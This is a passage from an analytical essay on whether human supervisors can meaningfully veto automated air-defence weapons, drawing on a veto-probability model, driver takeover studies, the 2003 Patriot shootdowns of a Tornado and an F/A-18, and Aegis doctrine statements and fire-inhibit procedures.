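The median is close to the average takeover time in the driving studies. There is also some evidence for the shape. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted the averages they collected better than a bell curve did. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that individual drivers' times usually have a long tail of slow responses too. The other two inputs, 0.9 and 0.5, are placeholders because nobody has measured them for weapon crews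 in a way that would justify particular numbers.

About 80% of responses arrive within 5 seconds. The natural logarithm of 5/3 is 0.51, which divided by 0.6 gives 0.85, and about 80% of a bell curve lies below 0.85 standard deviations above its centre. The stop probability is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.80, or 36%.

| Override window | Responses in time | Wrongful shot stopped, automatic mode | Wrongful shot stopped, semi-automatic mode |
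|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 25% | 11% | 89% |
| 5 s | 80% | 36% | 64% |
| 10 s | 98% | 44% | 56% |
| 20 s | over 99% | 45% | 55% |

In semi-automatic mode, a wrongful shot goes ahead only if the supervisor notices the proposal, wrongly accepts it and approves it in time. With these inputs, that happens 11% of the time at 2 seconds and at most 45% of the time. The columns for the two modes add up to 100% only because the supervisor is assumed to judge correctly exactly half the time.

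With a 2-second window, the two modes differ greatly, but almost entirely because in one of them the system holds fire when nobody answers. Holding fire in those cases would also block at least three quarters of the interceptions the ship needs. With a 20-second window, the modes differ by 10 percentage points, which is the share of engagements the supervisor never notices. So when the window is long and the supervisor is paying attention, the choice of mode matters much less for safety than the supervisor's ability to recognise a mistake.

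The collapse claim is strongest when the veto window is short. With 2 seconds, the veto stops about one wrongful shot in nine, and with half a second it would stop practically none. The critics' premise that people cannot notice, judge and act in a few seconds is too strong at 5 seconds, when four in five supervisors who have seen the mistake act in time. Beyond 10 seconds, extra time adds almost nothing. However long the window, the probability of stopping a wrongful shot can never exceed 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, because the supervisor misses the other wrongful shots or believes they are correct.

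In the earlier example of a ship under attack, the supervisor has 71 or 20 seconds to respond to a single missile, and in this model either is long enough that time would not be a limit. If eight missiles arrive together, the supervisor has 9 or 2.5 seconds for each, and the chance of stopping an engagement is 43% or 17%, respectively.

### Where the model is too simple

Relative to the mean, the model's spread is wider than in most driving experiments. The standard deviation of the takeover time is about two thirds of the mean in the model, compared with about a quarter to three fifths in the 28 examples Liang and colleagues list. If sigma were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the stop probability would be 7% at 2 seconds, 40% at 5 and 45% at 10, so the conclusion would be much the same.

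A more serious simplification is that the model treats judgement as fixed. People with more time use it to look around, and may judge better as a result. In the choice test by Woods and colleagues, slower participants tended to be more accurate. The driving research behind the proposed five-second minimum suggests the same. The 45% ceiling would therefore rise somewhat as the window grew, so the model probably underrates long windows.

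How much extra time would improve a supervisor's judgment depends on whether they can use it well, perhaps by calling another unit. Looking at the same symbol for a minute may not help. Cummings and colleagues write that Patriot operators in automatic mode have about 15 seconds to veto, and consider this too short to sort out false targets or ask anyone else whether an aircraft is friendly.

Suppose, in the model, that such a call raises the supervisor's chance of judging correctly from 0.5 to 0.9 but makes the median response time 20 seconds. With a 15-second window, a supervisor who makes the call stops 26% of wrongful shots, while one who relies on the screen stops 45%. Calling stops more wrongful shots than relying on the screen once the window exceeds about 22 seconds, and it stops 78% with a one-minute window. A reaction time of a few seconds therefore does not show that a 15-second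 veto window is adequate, because it covers only pressing the button, not finding out whether to press it.

The formula also counts only wrongful engagements, so a supervisor who vetoed everything would get a perfect score for judgement while leaving the ship undefended. A serious measurement would also have to count mistaken vetoes.

### From drivers to weapon crews

Crews may well be faster than the drivers in these experiments. A trained operator who is already at the console, expects an attack and knows which control to press has several advantages over a volunteer reading a newspaper. Practice also helps, since drivers were one second faster at their second takeover. Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used simulators. Liang and colleagues compared the pooled average with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which took about 1.14 seconds on average,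 less than half as long.

Other features of the experiments make people look better than they would be on a real watch. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request after only 30 to 45 seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that the studies left participants who never reacted out of the average. In the stop-probability model, those people belong in the first factor. Zhang and colleagues add that accidents may come from extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot show how long a safe time budget is.

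The most important difference between a driving takeover and weapon supervision is what the alert means. A takeover request means that the automation has reached its limit, so drivers know they have to act. A weapon system's alert announces an engagement that its computer has classified as correct, so the supervisor has to work out whether something is wrong, usually from the same display that presents the target as hostile. Takeover experiments therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about how fast a supervisor can act after deciding to object, but very little about how often the supervisor will decide to.

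Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, divide military research on people and robots into two kinds. In the first, civilian findings carry over with little change, as when a farm robot's search for weeds resembles surveillance. In the second, soldiers work under injury, fear and exhaustion with poor communications, so researchers have to produce new knowledge for those conditions. Air defence under attack surely belongs to the second kind. Neither Hepworth and colleagues nor Kahn reports new experiments, so their warnings about military supervision are arguments about what to expect.

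Interviews with trained operators suggest that they worry more about understanding the system than about speed. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 people who operated Patriot or trained and evaluated its crews. The interviewees ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average of 6.9, and difficulty in putting critical information together came second, with 5.6. Asked which one skill would help most, they gave 31 answers, of which 8 concerned knowledge of the system, 7 concerned critical or adaptive thinking, and only 4 concerned faster mental processing.

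Automation bias ranked near the bottom, with an average of 3.0. Crews may rarely defer to the system without thinking, or those who do may seldom realise it. The warrant officers who specialise in the system were more worried about automation bias than others were. Drzymala and colleagues thought greater knowledge might make soldiers more aware of the danger, but their groups were too small to test this. Interview opinions are also weak evidence of how crews behave under fire, and what crews did in the 2003 shootdowns gives more reason to worry about their trust in the system.

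### Raising each factor

Defenders of supervision can reply that all three factors can change. Training, alerts and independent information can raise all of them, though the evidence is better for some of these measures than for others.

Alerts have the clearest effect on noticing and speed. In the driving studies, alerts that people could hear or feel saved 1.4 seconds over purely visual ones. But supervisors soon start to ignore an alert that sounds for every engagement, and Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake requests that came too early for false alarms. A more useful alert would sound only when something contradicts the classification, such as a track that follows a published airline route. The contradicting evidence has to come from a source other than the sensor and software that produced the mistake.

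Crews can also stay more alert if they sometimes do the work themselves. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a system could switch its automation off for a period every hour. In a weapon system, that would mean spending quiet periods in semi-automatic mode. They cite experiments in which automation that adapts to the operator's workload improved performance and awareness, though an hourly switch is cruder.

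Independent information should improve a supervisor's judgement the most. In the letter test, a second cue made people both faster and more accurate. They took 527 milliseconds and were right 96.3% of the time when a letter differed from the target in both colour and shape. When only one feature differed, they took about 575 milliseconds and were right between 92 and 93% of the time. The gain is larger in the earlier example of a supervisor's objections. If an independent source let the supervisor tell right engagements from wrong ones 99.9% of the time instead of 90%, the share of justified objections would rise from one in twelve to about ten in eleven.

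Training is harder to assess. Repetition clearly makes people faster, but a supervisor needs practice in recognising the rare case in which the system is wrong. Hawley and colleagues quote a recommendation from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, for training on complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". They distinguish routine expertise, which is enough when everything works, from the adaptive expertise that crews need when it doesn't. They also report that automation often makes preparation for the job more demanding, and they doubted that the army would provide that preparation. The obstacles were short training times, career patterns that move people on, poor training practices and some trainees' lack of motivation. Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven ways to improve the training of Patriot crews, but their proposals don't show how many more wrongful engagements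 a crew trained that way would stop.

With the model's illustrative inputs, the value of each improvement depends heavily on the window.

| Improvement | 2 s window | 5 s window | 10 s window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 36% | 44% |
| Notices 98% instead of 90% | 12% | 39% | 48% |
| Median response of 2 s instead of 3 s | 23% | 42% | 45% |
| Judges 80% correctly instead of 50% | 18% | 58% | 70% |
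| All three | 39% | 73% | 78% |

Faster responses double the probability of stopping a wrongful shot when the supervisor has 2 seconds to object, but barely raise it when the supervisor has 10. Better judgement is the most valuable improvement in windows of 5 seconds or more. Drilling supervisors to press the button sooner therefore helps mainly in the shortest windows, where even a crew with all three improvements would fail to stop about six in ten wrongful shots.

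## What happened in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Tornado is the main combat example behind the proposed five-second minimum, but the inquiries found a more complicated cause than lack of time. In both cases someone gave an order that led to the launch, rather than a supervisor simply watching the system fire and failing to stop it.

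### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two or three soldiers watch the screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates a group of batteries. The system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Scharre notes in *Army of None* that crews can set the mode separately for each kind of threat and can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode.

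Patriot's automatic mode came from a weapon built for nuclear war. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him its engagement rules were adapted from the logic in Safeguard, the first American ballistic missile defence to enter service, which the army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once somebody gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran the engagement. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to stop a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, when commanders would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, where misidentification is much more likely.

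His main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode was "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence what the system engages while it is working. A crew could switch the mode on and could try to stop a bad engagement, but had few ways to steer the system in between. Defenders of on-the-loop supervision rely on the supervisor being able to do more than veto, and Patriot's designers had provided few ways to do so.

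The army at first agreed that automatic mode was unsuitable. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found that the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and when Patriot entered service in 1984 the army told units not to use the mode. From 1988 the army upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting them was too fast and complex for a person to approve each step. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war. The army still came out of it very confident in the system, and then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

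### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, and was at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

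The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. These missiles home in on radar signals. Patriot's software classified tracks by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq.

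The crew then checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radar sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. No reply came. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew fired.

The IFF check was a weak safeguard. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. But the software also used the lack of an IFF reply to help recognise hostile missiles, so the same fault helped to cause the computer's mistake and then seemed to confirm it. The previous section argued that a supervisor needs information independent of the system's, and this crew had almost none. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,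 reached the same conclusion. He found that the battery relied on a single source of identification, the encrypted form of IFF, and had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

Scharre goes further and writes that the battery couldn't have seen a reply even if the Tornado had sent one, because the codes were missing. But the British board found that the battery's encrypted interrogator was working throughout and that an encrypted reply would have prevented the launch.

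The board blamed eight factors, including "autonomous Patriot battery operation". This meant that the battery was operating without its battalion headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

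The shorter figure for the crew's decision time, less than 10 seconds, also appears in Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), but he mentions it in passing, while making a point about ballistic missiles, and doesn't explain where it comes from. The British board's figure of about a minute is better evidence because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Both figures could be right if the crew spent most of the minute working out what the track was and only the last few seconds deciding whether to shoot.

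The officer in charge, a 22-year-old lieutenant, had about a minute, which was enough time to consult others. According to Scharre, she radioed the other Patriot units to ask whether they could see an anti-radiation missile. None could, but their answers were little help because their radars may have been in the wrong place to see one.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. A crew that believed it was tracking an anti-radiation missile also had a strong reason to hurry, since a real one would have been seconds from hitting its radar.

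The crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop. The Ministry of Defence doesn't name the mode, but it states that the crew launched the missile, and Scharre describes the lieutenant weighing the evidence and deciding to fire. The shootdown is therefore not evidence that vetoes fail, or that a few seconds are too short to use one. It fits the wider worry that a hurried approval may be no better than a hurried veto, but the evidence for that is mixed. The crew's training encouraged it to accept what the computer proposed, yet the lieutenant did look for reasons to doubt the track and found none, largely because the battery had so few sources to check.

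The American inquiry found no negligence. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. The British inquiry listed eight factors, five of which concerned Patriot's software, rules, training, communications and identification procedures. Repairing the Tornado would not have removed those five.

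### Launchers on standby

Scharre reports that after the Tornado shootdown, the army ordered Patriot crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. This suggests that some batteries had been using automatic mode against them, although the crew that shot down the Tornado had decided to fire. Units also began to keep their launchers on standby, which lets the radar track targets but prevents the launchers from firing until somebody brings them to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage anything.

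The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to react. Crews now had to keep two settings in mind, and what happened to a hostile track depended on both.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile (semi-automatic mode) | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Ballistic missile (automatic mode) | No launch | Launch unless somebody stops it |

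The crew had to take two steps before the system could fire at an anti-radiation missile, and the second was an explicit authorisation. For a ballistic missile, the only step was bringing the launchers to ready. If the system was already displaying a ballistic missile, an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, even though it sounded like preparation.

### The F/A-18

Ten days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battalion was protecting American troops advancing on Baghdad. Its batteries stood in a line along the main road instead of spread over an area as usual. Scharre writes that their radars probably interfered with one another, which produced a false track of a ballistic missile.

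At the battalion's command post, the officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the officer either didn't know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher immediately fired two interceptors toward the place where the missile was supposed to be.

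Those interceptors were PAC-3s, a newer type that carries its own radar seeker and destroys a target by hitting it. There was no incoming missile to find, so the seekers locked on to a nearby F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the interceptors coming and tried to evade them, but both struck his aircraft and killed him.

Central Command described the error differently. According to its summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. As one report seemed to confirm another, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The newspaper also reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley describes an order to get ready. An order to bring automatic launchers to ready could fit both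 descriptions.

If Scharre is right about the cause, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile once in a hundred hours. If the errors are unrelated, both radars will show one in the same hour only about once in 10,000 hours, so two matching reports are strong evidence of a real missile. If the radars are interfering with each other, one cause produces both errors, and the second report adds very little evidence. A crew that didn't know about the interference had good reason to treat the two reports as independent.

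Some of the soldiers knew that false tracks were appearing. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Texas television station CBS 11, draws on Riggs's weeks with the battalion in Kuwait and on unnamed army sources. His crew was present when a contractor's employee shouted into the operations centre, telling the soldiers not to shoot because the missile on their screens was a Navy F/A-18. Commanders reported false tracks to their superiors daily. A battery in Jordan had seen the same problem before the war, and an internal army briefing later concluded that sharing its experience could have reduced the harm. But his sources said the track on 2 April was unlike any false one they had seen, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself.

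Riggs also reports that an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could check. Whether the check would have helped depends on which account of the track is correct. If the radar had mistaken the jet for a missile, its speed should have shown that it was an aircraft. If the track instead came from interference, it may have shown any speed, and the jet would have appeared elsewhere on the screen, correctly marked as an aircraft.

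This case is closer than the Tornado shootdown to what critics of on-the-loop supervision describe. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired with practically no time for anyone in the van to override it. But the standby setting had prevented firing until an officer with authority over the weapon ended standby. The failure came from the officer's mistaken belief that the system would wait for another decision, rather than from a veto that was too slow.

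According to Riggs's sources, officers at another battery in the battalion, about 100 miles to the south, saw the system reclassify the other F/A-18 of the pair from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Their battery was further back, which gave them more time, and they held fire to examine the flight data despite orders to launch. The next day, the battery involved in White's death saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers didn't trust the system and did nothing.

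These refusals are evidence that Patriot crews could recognise a false missile when they had time or reason to doubt. The accounts rely on unnamed sources, though, and the crew that ignored 15 tracks was probably sceptical because of the shootdown the night before. The refusals also don't show that a veto works. If the launchers were on standby, as they were supposed to be, the system would have held fire unless the officers acted.

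### Whether anyone could have aborted the missiles

Operators can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, and the army's board of inquiry thought that somebody should have done so on 2 April. Hawley writes that the board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers brought to ready, because it judged that there was enough evidence after launch to justify ending the engagement. He thought the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning a clear case of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how obvious it was beforehand. He argues that both crews had acted as the army had trained them to act, and that their commanders had encouraged them to believe the system was more reliable than it was. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

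Both sides can be right, because the board's finding is about what the information on the screens would have supported, while Hawley's objection is about what a trained crew could reasonably have made of it in the seconds available. The dispute matters here because an abort was the only veto left after launch. To use it, the officer would have had to doubt two batteries' reports of a missile, after giving an order that the officer didn't regard as an order to fire. In the previous section's model, that puts the chance of judging correctly near zero, however much time is available.

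Nobody can say with confidence how much time there was to abort. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. Scharre writes only that the missiles hit seconds after launch. The board may have had better evidence than the public has seen, but without a recording of those seconds, its view that an abort was feasible is an opinion.

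### Withdrawing permission to fire

Patriot units were under the operational control of the US Air Force. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. No battery fired again during the campaign.

This restriction was a very effective form of human control, imposed by people far from any console who had hours to decide. It prevented wrongful launches by preventing nearly all launches. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval from the Air Force, so the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". The Iraqis happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If they had, the restriction might have led to more deaths than the two shootdowns did. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

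The army later gave crews a less drastic option. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It did what standby was supposed to do, but an order to prepare could no longer also act as an order to fire. In effect, it gave crews one of the leverage points that Hawley had found missing.

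### Counting the errors

Published figures for Patriot's error rate in 2003 vary because people count different incidents. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against real ballistic missiles and two fratricides, a rate of 18%. Scharre counts 12 incidents and three fratricides, or 25%. In his third fratricide, on 24 March, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery and knocked out its radar, without injuring anyone.

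For the question of supervision, two out of 11 is the better figure, because in the F-16 case the pilot fired on friendly forces and Patriot's operators had no engagement to stop. But that rate, 18%, is still very uncertain. If the 11 engagements were a random sample of what Patriot does in such a war, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 52%. The figure also mixes the two modes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado authorised the launch, and Scharre describes the same crew's lieutenant deciding to fire on a real ballistic missile the day before. Nobody can calculate an error rate for automatic mode alone without a record of the mode used in each engagement.

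Patriot looks much safer when its shootdowns are measured per sortie instead of per launch. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one coalition aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The board called the missile defence itself a "substantial success" because Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage.

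Both figures can be true because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, by about 4,000 to one in the board's estimate. With some 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. If, for illustration, there were two million such observations and the system mistook one in a million for a missile, it would have been right 99.9999% of the time and still have reported two false missiles alongside nine real ones. A crew that saw only the 11 hostile symbols could not have known from the system's accuracy that nearly one in five was wrong.

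The board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair encrypted IFF, which had performed very badly, and improve the exchange of information between air-defence systems. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire, and more control wouldn't have helped it much without a working IFF or a view of the surrounding airspace.

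Riggs reports that Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks, which the army's published record of the war left out. If that is right, almost all of them ended without a launch. Some probably vanished before the system could fire, and others appeared while the launchers were unable to fire. In at least some cases, though, people saw a hostile symbol and didn't believe it. Any rate based on launches alone omits these cases and so understates what the operators contributed.

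### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent most of the summer and autumn on the resulting study, the Patriot Vigilance project. They read the inquiries' documents, interviewed people around the base and watched crews train. Vane wanted them to explain how the army had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, not to reconstruct the shootdowns again.

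The team traced the problem to "undisciplined automation" by the designers, which means automating whatever the technology allows and leaving the rest to operators without finding out whether people can do it. Patriot's operators were supposed to catch the system's mistakes in classifying tracks, but the developers only assumed that they could and never tested it. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers didn't fully correct the fault and the trainers didn't teach crews about it.

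The second finding concerned the crews, who relied on the machine more than its performance justified. The team called this automation misuse, of which automation bias is one form, and blamed it on the army more than on the soldiers. Training consisted of drills that crews could perform by rote, the army put inexperienced people in key positions, and the culture was one of "trusting the system without question". The army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon to entrust to crews with so little training.

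Hawley concluded from this work that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Critics of supervised weapons also claim that on-the-loop supervision amounts to no control, but their reason is that the crew has too little time to intervene, however well trained it is. Hawley's argument depends on what the crew understands, so the same weapon could be under control with one crew and not with another. It also applies when the crew has plenty of time or has to approve each shot. That makes it a better explanation of the Tornado shootdown, where time was probably not the main limit.

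Hawley has since become more pessimistic. In 2017 he wrote that he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision, and that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably was in many respects unreasonable. This view is close to the critics', but he doesn't oppose automatic modes. He thinks a high degree of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, when operators could also do harm by intervening too much.

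Hawley's diagnosis has some weight because he warned of the problem in advance. In 1992, after the first Gulf War, he wrote a paper warning the army about relying on automatic mode, and a senior warrant officer who had worked on the 2003 investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. But this is Hawley's own account, and he concedes that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of error but very poor at predicting how many or when. The project also covered only two accidents, with no comparison group of crews that had better training or used a different mode. It makes a good case that training and design contributed to the losses, but it can't show how many wrongful shots a better crew would have prevented.

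In 2006 the army tested new Patriot software that was supposed to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley's team took part as evaluators and found that simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test didn't settle whether people can supervise such a system, because the crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the performance it was meant to produce.

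## How Aegis ships limit automatic fire in advance

Aegis, which runs the radar and weapons on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, gives its crews far more influence over automatic fire than Patriot crews had in 2003. The Navy first fielded it in 1983, and more than 80 warships had it by 2018. Months before a ship deploys, its crew begins writing the rules for which threats the computer may fire at by itself. This makes Aegis a good case for examining whether a supervisor can have control that doesn't depend on quick reactions.

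### Four settings

Most of what the public knows about the settings comes from Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and described them in *Army of None*.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the tracks | Direct the whole engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to fire |
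| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the set conditions | Nothing, once the setting is active and the weapons are live |

Auto SM sounds automatic, but it keeps a person in the loop, as Semi-Auto does. Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop.

A crew can use different settings for different threats. Scharre gives the example of a crew that uses Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The computer would then need a human decision before firing at an airliner it recognised as an aircraft, even while it fired at missiles unaided. The arrangement fails when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did with the Tornado.

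*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), written by a Navy commander at the Naval War College, confirms much of this, though not the names of the settings. Montgomery writes that Aegis can go from detection to launch without human input while people monitor it, and that the Navy deliberately puts a human "break" before the engagement, partly through the rules that crews write and partly through a switch with a key. She cites Scharre for the switch, so the two accounts aren't wholly independent, but she also drew on interviews with Aegis operators.

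### Doctrine statements

The Navy calls the rules doctrine statements. Each one is an if-then instruction that a crew member enters into the system's central computer. According to Montgomery, the conditions can cover a track's position, course, speed and identity, whether it is in the air or on the sea, and how it answers an IFF check. An invented example is "if a track is in the air, flying towards the ship below 30 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, with no friendly IFF reply, then engage it." An airliner at cruising height would not meet the height condition, no matter what else went wrong.

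A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the statements, and the captain approves them. The board considers the mission, the intelligence and the region, so a ship bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific. Crews usually sort the statements into one set for ordinary conditions, when there is time to examine each threat, and another for saturation attacks. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that he would test how the saturation statements overlapped, then group them so that one button activated them all.

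When a ship arrives in a region, the crew tests its doctrine statements against the real traffic there. The radar and the doctrine run as they would in combat, but the fire inhibit switch keeps the weapons disabled. The switch needs a key. When the key is out, or in with the light showing red, no voltage can reach the missiles. Turning the key to the right turns the light green and enables the weapons. If a fishing fleet's helicopter or traffic on a local air route matches a statement during the test, the crew sees the match on a screen and no missile launches.

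Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that authority to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch in the combat information centre, but only by written order. When Galluch took command of his destroyer, he had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships, whereas the lieutenant who decided to fire on the Tornado had just finished training. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready, because activating it takes seconds. He preferred to keep people in the loop as much as possible. He argued for automation on the grounds that a watch of ten or twelve people, busy with fighters, helicopters and patrol boats, can miss some of the cruise missiles coming in from several directions.

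Scharre concludes that Aegis automation captures the intentions of its users, while Patriot's captured those of its designers. This difference holds only as far as the users understand the doctrine statements they have written. Montgomery's interviews with operators suggest that many don't trust the system to fire under supervision alone, partly because they don't clearly understand how the statements interact inside it. Galluch's tests of overlapping statements are meant to address this problem. As Scharre admits, they can't fully solve it, because peacetime tests show a crew only how its statements behave in peacetime traffic.

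### A demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch had a team of qualified sailors show Scharre the settings in a simulator, with Galluch playing the captain. Each run used a simulated track.

1. **Manual.** The sailors worked out a firing solution and reported each step. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key to green and then gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. The whole process took well under a minute.
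2. **Semi-Auto.** The officer had already turned the key back to red. With the doctrine active, the computer produced part of the solution, which cut the time by more than half.
3. **Auto SM.** The key went to red again, a new track appeared, the key went to green, and the team fired.
4. **Auto-Special.** The team activated the doctrine with the key still at red, so nothing could launch when the track appeared. Galluch ordered the key to green. A handful of heartbeats later a sailor announced that the missiles were away, and the officer turned the key straight back to red.
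5. **Abort.** The team repeated the Auto-Special shot, and Galluch ordered them to abort the missile after launch. They pushed a button, and a few seconds later it vanished from the radar, destroyed in flight.

In the earlier example, a ship first sees a sea-skimming missile 25 km away. The crew has about 79 seconds from detection to the last useful launch if the missile is subsonic, and about 28 seconds if it is supersonic, including the 8 seconds allowed for processing. Manual fire fits within the first limit, and Semi-Auto barely fits within the second. So Galluch's preference for people in the loop looks practicable against one or two missiles, even fast ones. But the times came from a practised team that knew a track was coming and had one target and clean data. A real watch would probably be slower.

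### Where the key leaves the crew

In the Auto-Special run, the computer had a target and was free to fire, but the ship would have held fire indefinitely if the officer had done nothing. Judged by what happens when the person does nothing, the crew was in the loop. Montgomery agrees, writing that the human break turns a system capable of supervised autonomy into a semi-autonomous one. Before the key is turned, then, the demonstration is not an example of on-the-loop supervision.

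Once the key is at green, the crew is on the loop and has a few seconds to stop a launch. If that means three to five seconds, then under the stop-probability model, whose inputs are made up, the supervisor would veto roughly a fifth to a third of wrongful shots before launch. The abort button extends the time to intervene by the missile's flight time.

The key is also a crude form of approval, because turning it releases every launch that satisfies an active Auto-Special statement. If five tracks qualify, it authorises all five engagements, including any that the officer hasn't looked at. If the person who ordered the key turned had forgotten which statements were active, the order could go wrong in the same way as the order to bring Patriot's launchers to ready.

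Turning the key back to red is just as crude, because it disables all the ship's weapons. An officer who doubts one of eight tracks must either stop that engagement in a narrower way or give up the defence against the other seven.

Galluch reserves Auto-Special for saturation attacks, which would overwhelm the watch. In such an attack, an officer who turned the key for each missile would lose most of the setting's benefit, so the key would presumably stay at green until the attack was over. The tight routine that impressed Scharre therefore applies to single targets, against which crews hardly need Auto-Special.

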